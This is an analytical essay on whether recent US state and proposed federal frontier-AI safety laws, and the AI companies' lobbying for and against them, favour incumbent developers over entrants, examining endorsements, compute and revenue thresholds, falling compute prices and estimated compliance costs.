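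OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for SB 315, which the Illinois Senate passed by 52 votes to 5 in May 2026. Zimmermann (2026), in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, notes that both had publicly endorsed the bill before it passed the legislature. Their support is easy to explain without assuming a plan to exclude rivals. A firm that already follows California's rules pays little to follow nearly identical ones in Illinois, and would pay more if each state wrote its own. An entrant that has to comply also benefits from uniformity, probably more than an incumbent does, because it has fewer lawyers to track the differences.

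### The Illinois liability bill

State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 in February 2026 as the Artificial Intelligence Safety Act, a name confusingly close to that of SB 315, the law Illinois eventually passed. SB 315 requires a large developer to have a safety framework, whereas SB 3444 would have rewarded a developer for having one by protecting it from liability if its model caused a disaster.

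The protection covered "critical harms". In the text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), these are the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer would escape liability for such a harm on three conditions:

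1. It did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.
2. It had published a "safety and security protocol" and adhered to it before releasing the model.
3. It had published a transparency report when it released the model.

Suppose a terrorist group uses a model to make a chemical weapon and kills 150 people. The victims' families learn that the developer skipped a test that most of its competitors run. Under ordinary negligence law, they could argue that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Under SB 3444, if the developer's protocol had never promised that test and the developer had met the other conditions, the families would instead have had to prove that it was reckless or meant to cause the harm.

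The threshold also had a perverse effect. The bill protected developers from liability only for critical harms, so a developer whose carelessness led to 99 deaths and less than $1 billion in damage could still have been liable in the ordinary way, but the protection would have begun at 100 deaths.

Developers, especially incumbents, could have earned the protection with little effort. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of topics such as testing, thresholds and security, which closely resemble those in SB 53. The developer chose its own thresholds, described the actions it "may take" on reaching them, and could redact trade secrets. No regulator or auditor had to approve the protocol. A developer could also qualify by complying with another state's similar framework. If it had already written a comparable protocol, it could instead qualify by accepting the European code's safety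 requirements or giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. The two publication conditions did not apply if the developer foresaw no material difference between a new model and one it had already evaluated.

OpenAI supported the bill. In a statement to CBS News, it emphasised transparency and consistent rules and favoured penalties like those in California and New York, though the bill as introduced set none. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That exaggerates a little, since reckless developers would have remained liable, but it is a fair description of how the bill treated careless ones. Anthropic testified for a competing bill, SB 3261, which would have required independent audits of developers' safety and child-protection plans.

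SB 3444 would probably have done little to entrench incumbents. It had no revenue threshold, so a newcomer could get the same liability protection once it had trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations or more than $100 million of computing. Firms with smaller models would have had no protection, but they are less likely to be sued over a catastrophe, and future victims stood to lose the most from the bill.

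SB 3444 looks much more like capture than SB 53 does. A leading developer supported the bill, which would have given developers a large private benefit, protection from liability, in return for documents that some of them already published. One can still defend trading liability protection for better safety practices, as Dean Ball does in his proposal for private certification. But his proposal would require developers to satisfy an outside certifying body first, whereas SB 3444 would have let them set the standard themselves.

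OpenAI did not get the bill passed. According to the Illinois General Assembly's official record, *SB3444* (2026), the Senate extended the bill's deadline several times, then sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May. A day earlier, the Senate had passed SB 315, which both companies supported. Industry influence evidently has limits, even in a legislature that wanted a standard the industry could accept.

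### The split in Massachusetts

The Massachusetts dispute was over how much outside checking developers should pay for. An early version of the state's economic development bill required large developers to have safety frameworks but left audits for a commission to consider, according to the Massachusetts Senate's *Fact Sheet & Highlights*. A stronger Senate proposal would make them hire independent evaluators to assess their models' catastrophic risks every four months. These safeguards would be the strictest of any state's, according to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026). The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that the proposal put Anthropic at odds with other big technology companies, which suggests that Anthropic was more favourable to it than they were.

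The Massachusetts Senate announced in *Senate Passes Economic Development Bill Investing in Housing, Research, and Responsible AI* (2026) that it had passed a bill with AI safety rules on 23 July 2026. Chelsea Record's *DiDomenico Secures $5 Million and Key Legislative Wins* (2026) reports that the Attorney General could sue developers who broke the rules, and quotes a senator looking forward to negotiating the final text in a conference committee.

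This split is hard to reconcile with any theory in which the leading firms act together to keep newcomers out. If frequent evaluations mainly hurt entrants, OpenAI and Google should have welcomed them. Their resistance suggests that they expected to bear much of the cost themselves. Anthropic may still have hoped to raise its rivals' costs, since it had invested more of its reputation in safety and may have found outside evaluation easier to accept. But those rivals would have been OpenAI and Google, and a law that shifts business from one incumbent to another doesn't entrench incumbents as a group, though it may be unfair.

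### Anthropic's draft federal bill

Anthropic's reputation as the company that wanted stricter rules suffered in October 2026, when Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft would require developers to have safety frameworks, publish reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to the Department of Commerce, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. Independent evaluators would also assess developers periodically, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

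The draft set a high bar for stopping a dangerous model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the department could stop a model only if there were a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The department would also need an order from a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend the model. The draft would have displaced some state laws as well.

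Many safety advocates were angry about the draft. The blogger thezvi collected their reactions in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, among the kindest of them, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly because the draft gave regulators almost no power to make further rules and made emergency shutdowns harder. He also objected that the government would not license the evaluators, who might then compete for the labs' business by offering the least troublesome audits. Nathan Calvin, a safety advocate, thought the draft would leave the public less protected than existing law does, partly because it would take away powers that state courts now have. Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, noted that the draft was weaker than the legislative framework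 Anthropic itself had published in June.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, read the draft as a victory for Anthropic's business interests over its safety concerns. That may be right, but the interest was probably protection from the executive branch rather than from new competitors. The federal government had barred Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026 and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, which gave the company an obvious reason to want a judge between itself and the government. Bullock similarly observed that the powers the draft weakened were the ones a president who disliked a particular AI company could most easily abuse.

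Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the company's draft federal bill in a statement that thezvi reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said that Anthropic had translated its June framework into legislative language at policymakers' request, and had taken the threshold for catastrophic harm directly from California law. That law, SB 53, was itself partly modelled on Anthropic's voluntary policy. But Cimino accepted that the company should reconsider the threshold, clarify the role of the states and find ways to stop developers from shopping around for lenient evaluators.

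By 30 November Amodei was asking for much more. In the proposals summarised by InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and under certain conditions the government could block training as well as release. States could go beyond the federal rules. A company that followed every rule would still be liable for harm it caused, the opposite of what SB 3444 offered. Some critics quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* still thought the proposals too weak. Whatever Anthropic's motives, its position moved a long way towards its critics' in six weeks.

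### Sacks's accusation and Clark's reply

The best-known accusation of capture came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, shortly after Newsom signed SB 53. He accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and held it mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack perplexing. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, he said Anthropic had backed SB 53 only because Congress had failed to act, and would have preferred one federal standard. He compared transparency reports to the labels on food and medicine, and argued that simple rules, with thresholds to protect start-ups, could benefit the whole industry.

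Sacks was right that Anthropic had influence. At that point it was the only major AI company to have publicly supported the bill. But an endorsement in the last weeks of a legislative process is weak evidence that one company was principally responsible for SB 53, let alone for a movement across many states. His accusation also holds only if the law hurts start-ups. Clark's point about thresholds answers the accusation only if those thresholds work, and we have to judge that from the text of the laws, not from what either man says about Anthropic's intentions.

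### The critics have interests too

Commercial interest is as much a reason to doubt a company's opposition to a law as its support for one. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations of capture, "particularly when corporate actors levy accusations" that seem to serve their own interests. Their examples include statements by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and by Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta.

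Investors in AI start-ups benefit if those start-ups can spend money on growth instead of compliance. In 2023 Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would fund candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. One expert in the interview study said that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. Sacks, too, was a venture capitalist. This doesn't make their predictions about start-ups wrong, but their warnings are no more disinterested than Anthropic's reassurances.

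Developers of open-weight models have a similar stake, because they may find it hard to follow rules designed for closed models. Meta released its Llama models with open weights, so it had reason to resist such rules even though it was a leading developer. The journalist Teddy Schleifer, quoted by thezvi, reported that Meta had put $65 million into its AI campaign for the 2026 midterm elections and later withdrew $25 million. Thezvi describes this as anti-regulation money. It would be odd for one of the richest incumbents to spend so heavily against regulation if the framework laws clearly benefited incumbents.

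New entrants lobby too, and one that seeks an exemption for itself can distort a law just as an incumbent can. Two of the experts in the interview study mentioned Mistral, a French AI start-up. Cédric O, a former senior French official, co-founded Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company.

Small firms' representatives sometimes object to duties that their members don't have. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, told Illinois legislators that the audits in SB 315 would be an "expensive requirement" for firms with few or no lawyers. The audit duty applies only to large developers with revenues above $500 million, so the statute does not impose that expense on a typical start-up. Kudon could still fairly worry that legislators might lower the threshold later, or that customers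 might come to expect audits from everyone.

Some critics have no AI models to sell, including the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly. Wei and colleagues cite its Max von Thun among the commentators who have warned that capture could leave AI policy ineffective, unsafe or unjust, or prevent regulation altogether. This concern is broader than Sacks's, and a stricter law might well be the remedy. When Governor Pritzker signed SB 315, he blamed the lack of a similar federal law on politicians who are "captive to special interests" (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). He saw capture in the absence of a federal law, whereas Sacks saw it in the passage of state laws. Companies lobbied on both sides, so the fact that they lobbied doesn't settle the matter.

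### What an endorsement can establish

At least three motives could explain why a leading developer endorses a framework law. Its executives may sincerely fear what AI could do. They may have noticed that the law requires little beyond what the company already does, which makes support an easy way to earn goodwill. Or they may hope that having to comply will hold back competitors. A company, or even one person, can have more than one of these motives.

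An endorsement helps to decide between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than under the other. In terms of probability,

odds after the endorsement = odds before × (chance of endorsing if the aim is exclusion ÷ chance of endorsing if the concern is sincere)

If a company would be 90% likely to endorse SB 53 whichever of the two motives it had, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1, and the endorsement doesn't change the odds of one motive over the other. Anthropic's endorsement would then give no one a reason to trust or suspect it more than before. The same holds if low compliance costs replace either motive as an explanation.

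The details of what companies ask for are more informative, though not conclusive. A firm that wanted to burden entrants would want the law to cover them, but OpenAI told Illinois legislators that a standard for the most capable models would let smaller companies thrive, and Anthropic's June framework would exempt most small developers. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the framework would cover only developers of very large models with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. The research test would burden a very well-funded newcomer even before it had customers, but not an ordinary start-up. Support for exemptions counts somewhat against the exclusion theory, but legislators might have rejected the bills without them, and a company that knew this would have supported the exemptions whatever its aim.

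OpenAI's record best fits a preference for cheap, uniform compliance. It accepted disclosure duties that resembled its own practice, sought protection from liability, and resisted Massachusetts' more demanding rules. Anthropic's record is harder to explain this way, because it opposed the liability protection and supported outside audits. But the leaked draft showed Anthropic privately offering Congress less than it had publicly called for in June. Wei and colleagues cite earlier reports that many AI companies support regulation in public but support it much less in private. A public endorsement may therefore be a poor guide even to what a company wants, and it doesn't show what compliance would cost a competitor.

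## Which developers do the thresholds cover?

Jack Clark answered the charge of regulatory capture by saying that thresholds protect start-ups. Whether they do depends on a few numbers in each law. The American texts set one test for the computation used to train a model and another for the developer's finances, while the European Union applies a test only to the model.

### The tests in the legal texts

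Under California's SB 53, a frontier model is a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. President Biden's executive order on AI, since rescinded, used the same figure (DLA Piper, 2025). A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. In AGORA's copy of the law, the definition includes a developer that "intends to use" enough computing power, so the law covers a laboratory once it starts a run that big, well before it releases anything.

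A frontier developer is *large* if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* warns that affiliates could include major investors. That seems right only for investors who control the developer. A venture fund with a 15% stake normally doesn't, so its revenue wouldn't count. But if one person controls both an AI laboratory and a car company, the car company's revenue counts towards the laboratory's $500 million.

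New York and Illinois use the same thresholds as California, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the three states' definitions "materially identical". According to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*, New York's original RAISE Act applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models, and it excluded universities doing academic research. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the 2026 amendment replaced this spending test with California's revenue threshold.

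The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records that legislators raised the bill's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed models below the compute threshold from its coverage to meet opponents' concerns. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. The higher revenue threshold mainly benefited developers with revenues between those two figures, who might well include promising entrants, so on this point lobbying against the bill helped entrants more than its supporters' first draft had.

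The European Union's compute threshold is ten times lower, at 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses "systemic risk", which brings heavier duties. A provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The Act has no revenue test, so small providers of such models have these duties too, although the code of practice allows small and medium-sized signatories simpler ways of complying. Under a rule of thumb in the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a firm that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than a third of the computation that went into the original.

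The federal bill keeps the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations but has three tiers. In the House of Representatives text, a large frontier developer must have had total revenue of more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the preceding 36 months. For a very large one, the figures are more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. Revenue of $50 million over three years averages less than $17 million a year, far below the states' revenue threshold, so it is the spending test that keeps most young companies out of the upper two tiers.

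| Law or bill | Model test | Further test for heavier duties | Affiliates |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year | Count |
| EU AI Act | More than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, as a presumption that the provider can rebut | None | Irrelevant, as there is no revenue test |
| FRONTIER Act, large | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Count |
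| FRONTIER Act, very large | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Count |

### What each tier owes

The three states require frontier developers below the revenue threshold to report incidents and forbid them from making misleading statements. Beyond that, they require little more than a transparency report with seven items: the developer's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. An employee who knew the model could probably write this in an afternoon. The developer doesn't have to disclose in the report whether anyone tested the model for dangerous abilities.

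Above the threshold, the framework and risk summaries also become compulsory, and the developer must review its framework every year. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) copies this division almost word for word, though New York's office must approve any reporting schedule that isn't quarterly. In Illinois, a developer that crosses the threshold after the start of 2028 has 90 days to commission its first audit.

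The federal bill's tiers are cumulative, and its lowest tier is harsher than the states'. A frontier developer of any size would face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation of the transparency or reporting rules, with each day counted as a separate violation. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could also suspend any frontier developer's model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, provisionally for 45 days and then for 90 days under a final order, which could be renewed on a new finding. A suspension that long might put a firm with only one model out of business, whereas an incumbent with several could keep selling the others. Still, it would be hard to argue that the government should leave such a dangerous model running for the sake of competition.

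Large developers under the bill would have to register and pay a fee, in addition to having the framework and the yearly audit. A privately held developer would have to name everyone who has owned at least 5% of it at any time in the past five years. Only very large developers would need an outside verifier.

### Four developers

The four developers below are invented, but each represents a kind of entrant discussed in the debate. "Basic" means the duties of a frontier developer that falls below the financial thresholds, and "full" means all the duties a law places on its most heavily regulated developers.

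| Developer | Three states | EU | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up that spends 10<sup>23</sup> operations fine-tuning another firm's model, which took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | None | None as provider of a systemic-risk model | None |
| Laboratory with a run of 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, $2 billion spent and no revenue | Basic | Full | Basic |
| Open-weight developer with a run of 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>, yearly revenue of $120 million and yearly AI spending of $400 million | Basic | Full | Large tier |
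| New AI unit of a retailer, with a run of 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>; group revenue of $40 billion and AI spending of $500 million a year | Full | Full | Large tier |

The fine-tuning start-up is the easiest case, though the drafting leaves some doubt. Because the statutes add the operations from the original run to those from fine-tuning, the start-up's altered model may well count as a frontier model. In California and New York this doesn't matter, since a frontier developer must itself have used that much computing power. Illinois and the federal bill omit that wording. Illinois refers to a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", and a lawyer could argue that the start-up did so with the other firm's help, though courts would probably reject this. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier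 AI Developers* (2026) reads New York's law as excluding companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models, though its list doesn't mention fine-tuning. Under the Commission's one-third rule, the start-up would need about 10<sup>26</sup> operations to become a provider, a thousand times what it used.

Under the state laws, the laboratory with no revenue has only the basic duties, however much it spends. It would also fall outside the federal bill's large tier, which requires both the revenue and the spending. Legislators could have chosen a test that covered it. New York's original test would have applied once the laboratory had spent $100 million on computing, and Anthropic's June framework would apply because of the laboratory's research budget. If the laboratory has a rich parent company, however, the parent's revenue counts and the laboratory loses its exemption.

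The bill would change the open-weight developer's duties the most. This developer earns too little for the states' heavier duties to apply, but over three years it takes in $360 million and spends $1.2 billion, so it would meet both tests for the bill's large tier. Because the bill would also displace the states' framework laws, the developer would need a framework, an audit and registration instead of a seven-item report. A developer with revenue of $600 million a year but AI spending of $200 million would no longer need a framework.

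The federal bill lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a substantial modification, so a developer that first sold access to a model and later published its weights might need to issue a second transparency report. European law exempts open-source models from some paperwork, unless they pose systemic risk.

The retailer's unit has the full duties in the states as soon as it begins its first run, even if it has no customers. Its parent's ordinary AI spending, such as on warehouse software, would also count towards the federal spending test. The federal definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary", whereas the states' definitions also cover direct control. Read literally, the federal definition would leave out a parent that owned its AI subsidiary directly. Congress would presumably close this gap, and a unit that was a division of the retailer rather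 than a subsidiary could not use it anyway.

Under the state laws, then, only one of these four developers owes the heavier duties before it earns anything, and it belongs to a group with $40 billion in sales. One would expect a law designed to keep out weak competitors to put those duties on developers without such backing.

### The falling price of 10<sup>26</sup> operations

A compute threshold stays where legislators put it, while computing gets cheaper. The cost of a run that just reaches the line is

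cost = operations ÷ (useful operations per chip per second × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

If a chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million. A developer with 32,000 such chips would finish in about three months. If the rental price fell by 30% a year, the same run would cost about $97 million after one year, $68 million after two and $48 million after three.

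The assumption about speed is reasonable for an older chip. Nvidia rates its H100, the usual training chip of 2023 and 2024, at just under 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in the common 16-bit format, and developers often get about 40% of that in practice. The newer B200 is rated at about 2.25 × 10<sup>15</sup>. At the same efficiency, training on B200s would take only 31 million chip-hours, so they would be cheaper if they rented for less than $4.50 an hour each.

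A 30% yearly fall in price is probably too fast if hardware is the only source of savings. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, has estimated that the performance a dollar buys improves by about 30% a year, which lowers the price of one operation by only 23% a year, since 1 ÷ 1.3 is about 0.77. At that rate, the run would still cost about $63 million after three years. A shortage of chips could keep the price high for longer.

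Lower-precision arithmetic reduces the cost further. The statutes count every integer or floating-point operation equally, and an H100 can do 8-bit operations at twice the rate of 16-bit ones. A developer that trained mostly in 8 bits could therefore reach the legal threshold for not much more than half the price, though with less precise arithmetic.

As the price of computing falls, more firms can afford to train a model above the threshold, while the leading developers' largest training runs move further above it. If the largest runs grew fourfold each year, they would be 64 times as large after three years. A model trained with just over 10<sup>26</sup> operations would still legally count as a "frontier" model, although by then it would be far behind the most advanced ones.

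The effect on an entrant depends on the second test. Under the state laws, cheaper computing brings a small developer under the basic duties only, because the revenue threshold doesn't fall with the price of chips. Inflation does lower the threshold in real terms. At 3% a year, $500 million would be worth about $372 million in today's money after ten years. Under the federal bill, a $48 million run would be less than 5% of the spending needed to reach the large tier.

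The European rule has no such second test. At the assumed prices, a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations costs about $14 million now and would cost less than $5 million in three years. Dean Ball warns that a fixed threshold will eventually cover firms that are unable to comply. This warning is therefore much more persuasive for the European rule than for SB 53, unless regulators raise the threshold in time or accept small providers' rebuttals.

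### How many developers are above the lines

Outsiders can't count the covered developers exactly, because companies seldom publish how much computing power they used. California's legislators evidently saw the problem. They told the state's Department of Technology that when it recommends changes, it should favour definitions that outsiders can verify.

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says "only a handful" of models exceed 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 3, released in 2025, used more than 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. "A handful" may already be too low, because leading developers have released several generations of models since then and the laws count reinforcement learning as well as the first training run.

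These figures are for models, and one developer may have many. If each developer had four models above the threshold in 2030, 200 models would come from 50 developers. Some of those developers would earn less than $500 million and have only the basic duties. But 50 would be far more than the few companies legislators had in mind, and most of the additional ones would be entrants.

For now, the states' heavier duties fall on a very small group. Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are the obvious members. Microsoft and Amazon have more than enough revenue to qualify, so their status depends on whether they have trained a model of their own with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The same five to seven companies would probably make up the federal bill's very large tier. This list is an informed guess based on the companies' size and the scale of their known models, and it leaves out Chinese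 developers, whose training runs are harder to estimate. Crowell & Moring notes that the state laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, including developers based abroad.

The European threshold covers more developers. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10<sup>25</sup> operations by June 2025, and the number must have grown since. Their developers include smaller companies that are still far below the American threshold.

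### Is computation a good measure of danger?

A model's training computation is at best a rough guide to what it can do. Better algorithms and data let developers get the same ability from fewer operations, so models below the threshold become more capable each year. Developers can also use distillation, training a small model on the output of a large one. The original RAISE Act covered a distilled model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. The amended act has no such rule, so the state laws impose no duties on a developer for a distilled model that took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, even if it is nearly as dangerous as the model it learned from.

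The statutes apply only to foundation models, which must have general outputs and a wide range of uses. A specialised model trained solely to design proteins would fall outside this definition however much computation its training used, even though it might be dangerously useful to someone developing a biological weapon.

The case for the compute test is that a developer can apply it before training a model. Engineers planning a training run know roughly how many operations it will take, but nobody knows in advance exactly what the model will be able to do. A test of dangerous abilities would fit the law's purpose more closely, but it would require every small developer to evaluate its model just to learn whether the law applied, and evaluation is one of the main burdens the thresholds are supposed to spare them.

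A compute threshold protects entrants better than it measures danger, because a firm that can pay for 10<sup>26</sup> operations has some money, whatever its model can do. But the less closely compute tracks danger, the more pressure there will be to lower the threshold or add other tests, and either change would burden small firms.

### The risky firm with little revenue

A revenue test has even less to do with danger than a compute test. Suppose the laboratory in the table trains the most capable model in the world and publishes its weights without testing whether it can help to make a nerve agent. As long as the laboratory has no revenue, none of the three states would require it to have a framework. It would still have to state which languages the model supports. It also must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk, though the safest way to comply would be to say nothing about it.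 If the model contributed to a disaster, the laboratory would have to report the incident.

California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that further legislation may then be necessary. It also wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". That reason doesn't apply to a laboratory that is at the frontier and small only in revenue, but such a laboratory is still exempt.

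A spending test would better suit a well-funded laboratory with an excellent model and no customers, since a laboratory that spends $2 billion can pay for a safety programme. Adding it as an alternative to the revenue test, as Anthropic proposed in June, would close most of the gap in coverage without affecting ordinary start-ups. It would also extend the heavier duties to the kind of entrant that might overtake the incumbents within a year or two. Legislators cannot protect every challenger and also cover every developer that might cause a catastrophe, because this kind of laboratory belongs to both groups.

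### The challenger that succeeds

The objection most relevant to entrenchment is that the thresholds exempt only firms that are no threat to OpenAI or Google. On this view, a start-up has to train very large models and win many customers to compete with them, and by then it will have crossed both thresholds.

That is true, but timing matters a lot to a young company. An entrant with $50 million in revenue that doubled every year would take more than three years to reach $500 million. Until then, it would owe only the states' basic duties. Once it reached $500 million, the full duties would take up one-tenth as large a share of its revenue as they would have at the start. The thresholds postpone the cost until the firm can pay it, and an exemption based on size can't do much more than that.

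The thresholds give the least protection to two kinds of serious challenger. One is a start-up that a large company controls or buys, because the test counts the parent's revenue as the start-up's own. This seems tolerable, since the parent can pay for compliance. The other is an independent developer in Europe, which has the full duties from its first model above 10<sup>25</sup> operations and may have no parent to help.

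Developers that cross a threshold also get more time to comply in some jurisdictions than in others. California's test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, and there is no general grace period, so a frontier developer whose revenue for the year passes $500 million in December must have a published framework when January begins. Under the federal bill, the figures would be checked monthly and developers would have 90 days to comply. A growing company can foresee crossing a revenue threshold months ahead, but under California's rule it must still write the framework before it knows for certain that it will need one.

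## What does compliance cost beside building a frontier model, and has entry slowed?

The thresholds determine which developers have to comply, but the entrenchment argument also depends on compliance being expensive. One economist in the 2024 interview study doubted that it could be, arguing that regulatory barriers are irrelevant beside a billion-dollar training run. No government seems to have published an estimate of what SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 costs a developer. The available estimates are for related rules and come from both supporters of stricter regulation and sceptics. Most are around a million dollars per model or per year.

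### Estimates from supporters and sceptics

The fiscal analysis of SB 53 prepared for California's legislators counted only the state's own costs. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations reported in August 2025 that the Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, mostly on eight staff. California's taxpayers bear that cost, but under Illinois's SB 315 each large developer will pay a share of the cost of administering the law. If those costs came to $2 million a year and six developers split them equally, each would owe about $333,000, and adding a seventh developer would lower each share.

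The most detailed estimate for a frontier developer is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which priced the duties in Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft AI Act. The Future Society is a non-profit that wanted stricter rules than the negotiators were then considering. It assumed that each model would need five extra people, on San Francisco salaries, for at least three months of internal evaluation. It also counted the cost of outside evaluators, including a second evaluation after failing the first, and of technical documentation and a quality management system. The total was about €824,000 for a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations and €1.4 million for one trained with 10<sup>26</sup>. The second figure was 0.07% of the nearly €2 billion that The Future Society estimated a developer would have to invest in such a model.

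That percentage may understate the burden. The €2 billion includes buying all the chips, which a developer could rent instead or reuse for its next model. At the $139 million calculated earlier for renting 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same compliance programme would add slightly more than 1%. The memo also left out the testing teams that leading companies already had, so it estimated the added cost for an incumbent, and an entrant without such a team would have to build one. The final Act also differs from the Parliament's draft, which covered risks to the environment and democracy as well as safety. Still, the bigger model in the estimate requires 33 times the investment but only 1.7 times the compliance spending, so the critics are right that most of the compliance cost is fixed.

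Some estimates are much higher. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one estimate that complying with the AI Act could account for up to 17% of an AI system's total cost, and another that it could cost up to €400,000 for some types of system. The 17% estimate dates from 2021, when the draft Act had no rules for general-purpose models and concentrated on products such as software for screening job applicants. A fixed cost is a large share of a small product's budget, but €400,000 would add about 0.3% to the cost of a $139 million training run.

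The nearest official American figure comes from a rule that the Department of Commerce proposed under President Biden's executive order, which would have required developers of the largest models to report to the department every quarter. According to *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), the department expected no more than 15 companies to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on this. That is 333 hours each for 15 companies, or 1,000 each if only five had to report. The US Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected that the estimate was far too low, and the head of a payments company guessed that compliance would cost each developer between $570,000 and $815,500 a year.

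For *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), Rinehart, of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, used several language models to estimate from the text of the original RAISE Act how long a frontier developer would need to comply. Their estimates were 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. He used the models as an alternative to official estimates, which he has good reason to distrust. He cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which found one official estimate that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

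This is weak evidence, since a language model has no records of how much work compliance took at real companies. The estimates were also for a harsher bill, which required third-party audits and banned unreasonably risky releases. But if the highest estimate is right and every hour costs $500, more than most companies pay their own lawyers, the first year would cost $1.4 million. Even with a sceptic's numbers and a high hourly rate, that is about what The Future Society expected for the largest model it considered.

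### A range for an entrant

None of these estimates covers an entrant that starts with nothing and takes on the full duties in the American states. The table below compares the costs of two hypothetical compliance programmes with several measures of a developer's size.

The light programme has three employees at $300,000 each, including overheads, and spends $300,000 on computing and outside tests and $200,000 on an audit (800 hours at $250 an hour). The heavy programme has 25 employees at $500,000 each and spends $3.5 million on tests and $4 million on an audit (10,000 hours at $400 an hour). Nobody has published a price for an Illinois audit, so both audit figures are guesses, the first meant to be too low and the second too high.

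| Compared with | Light programme, $1.4 million | Heavy programme, $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| A rented run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, $139 million | 1% | 14% |
| Yearly revenue at the states' threshold, $500 million | 0.3% | 4% |
| A training run costing $1 billion | 0.1% | 2% |
| Yearly AI spending of $2 billion | 0.07% | 1% |

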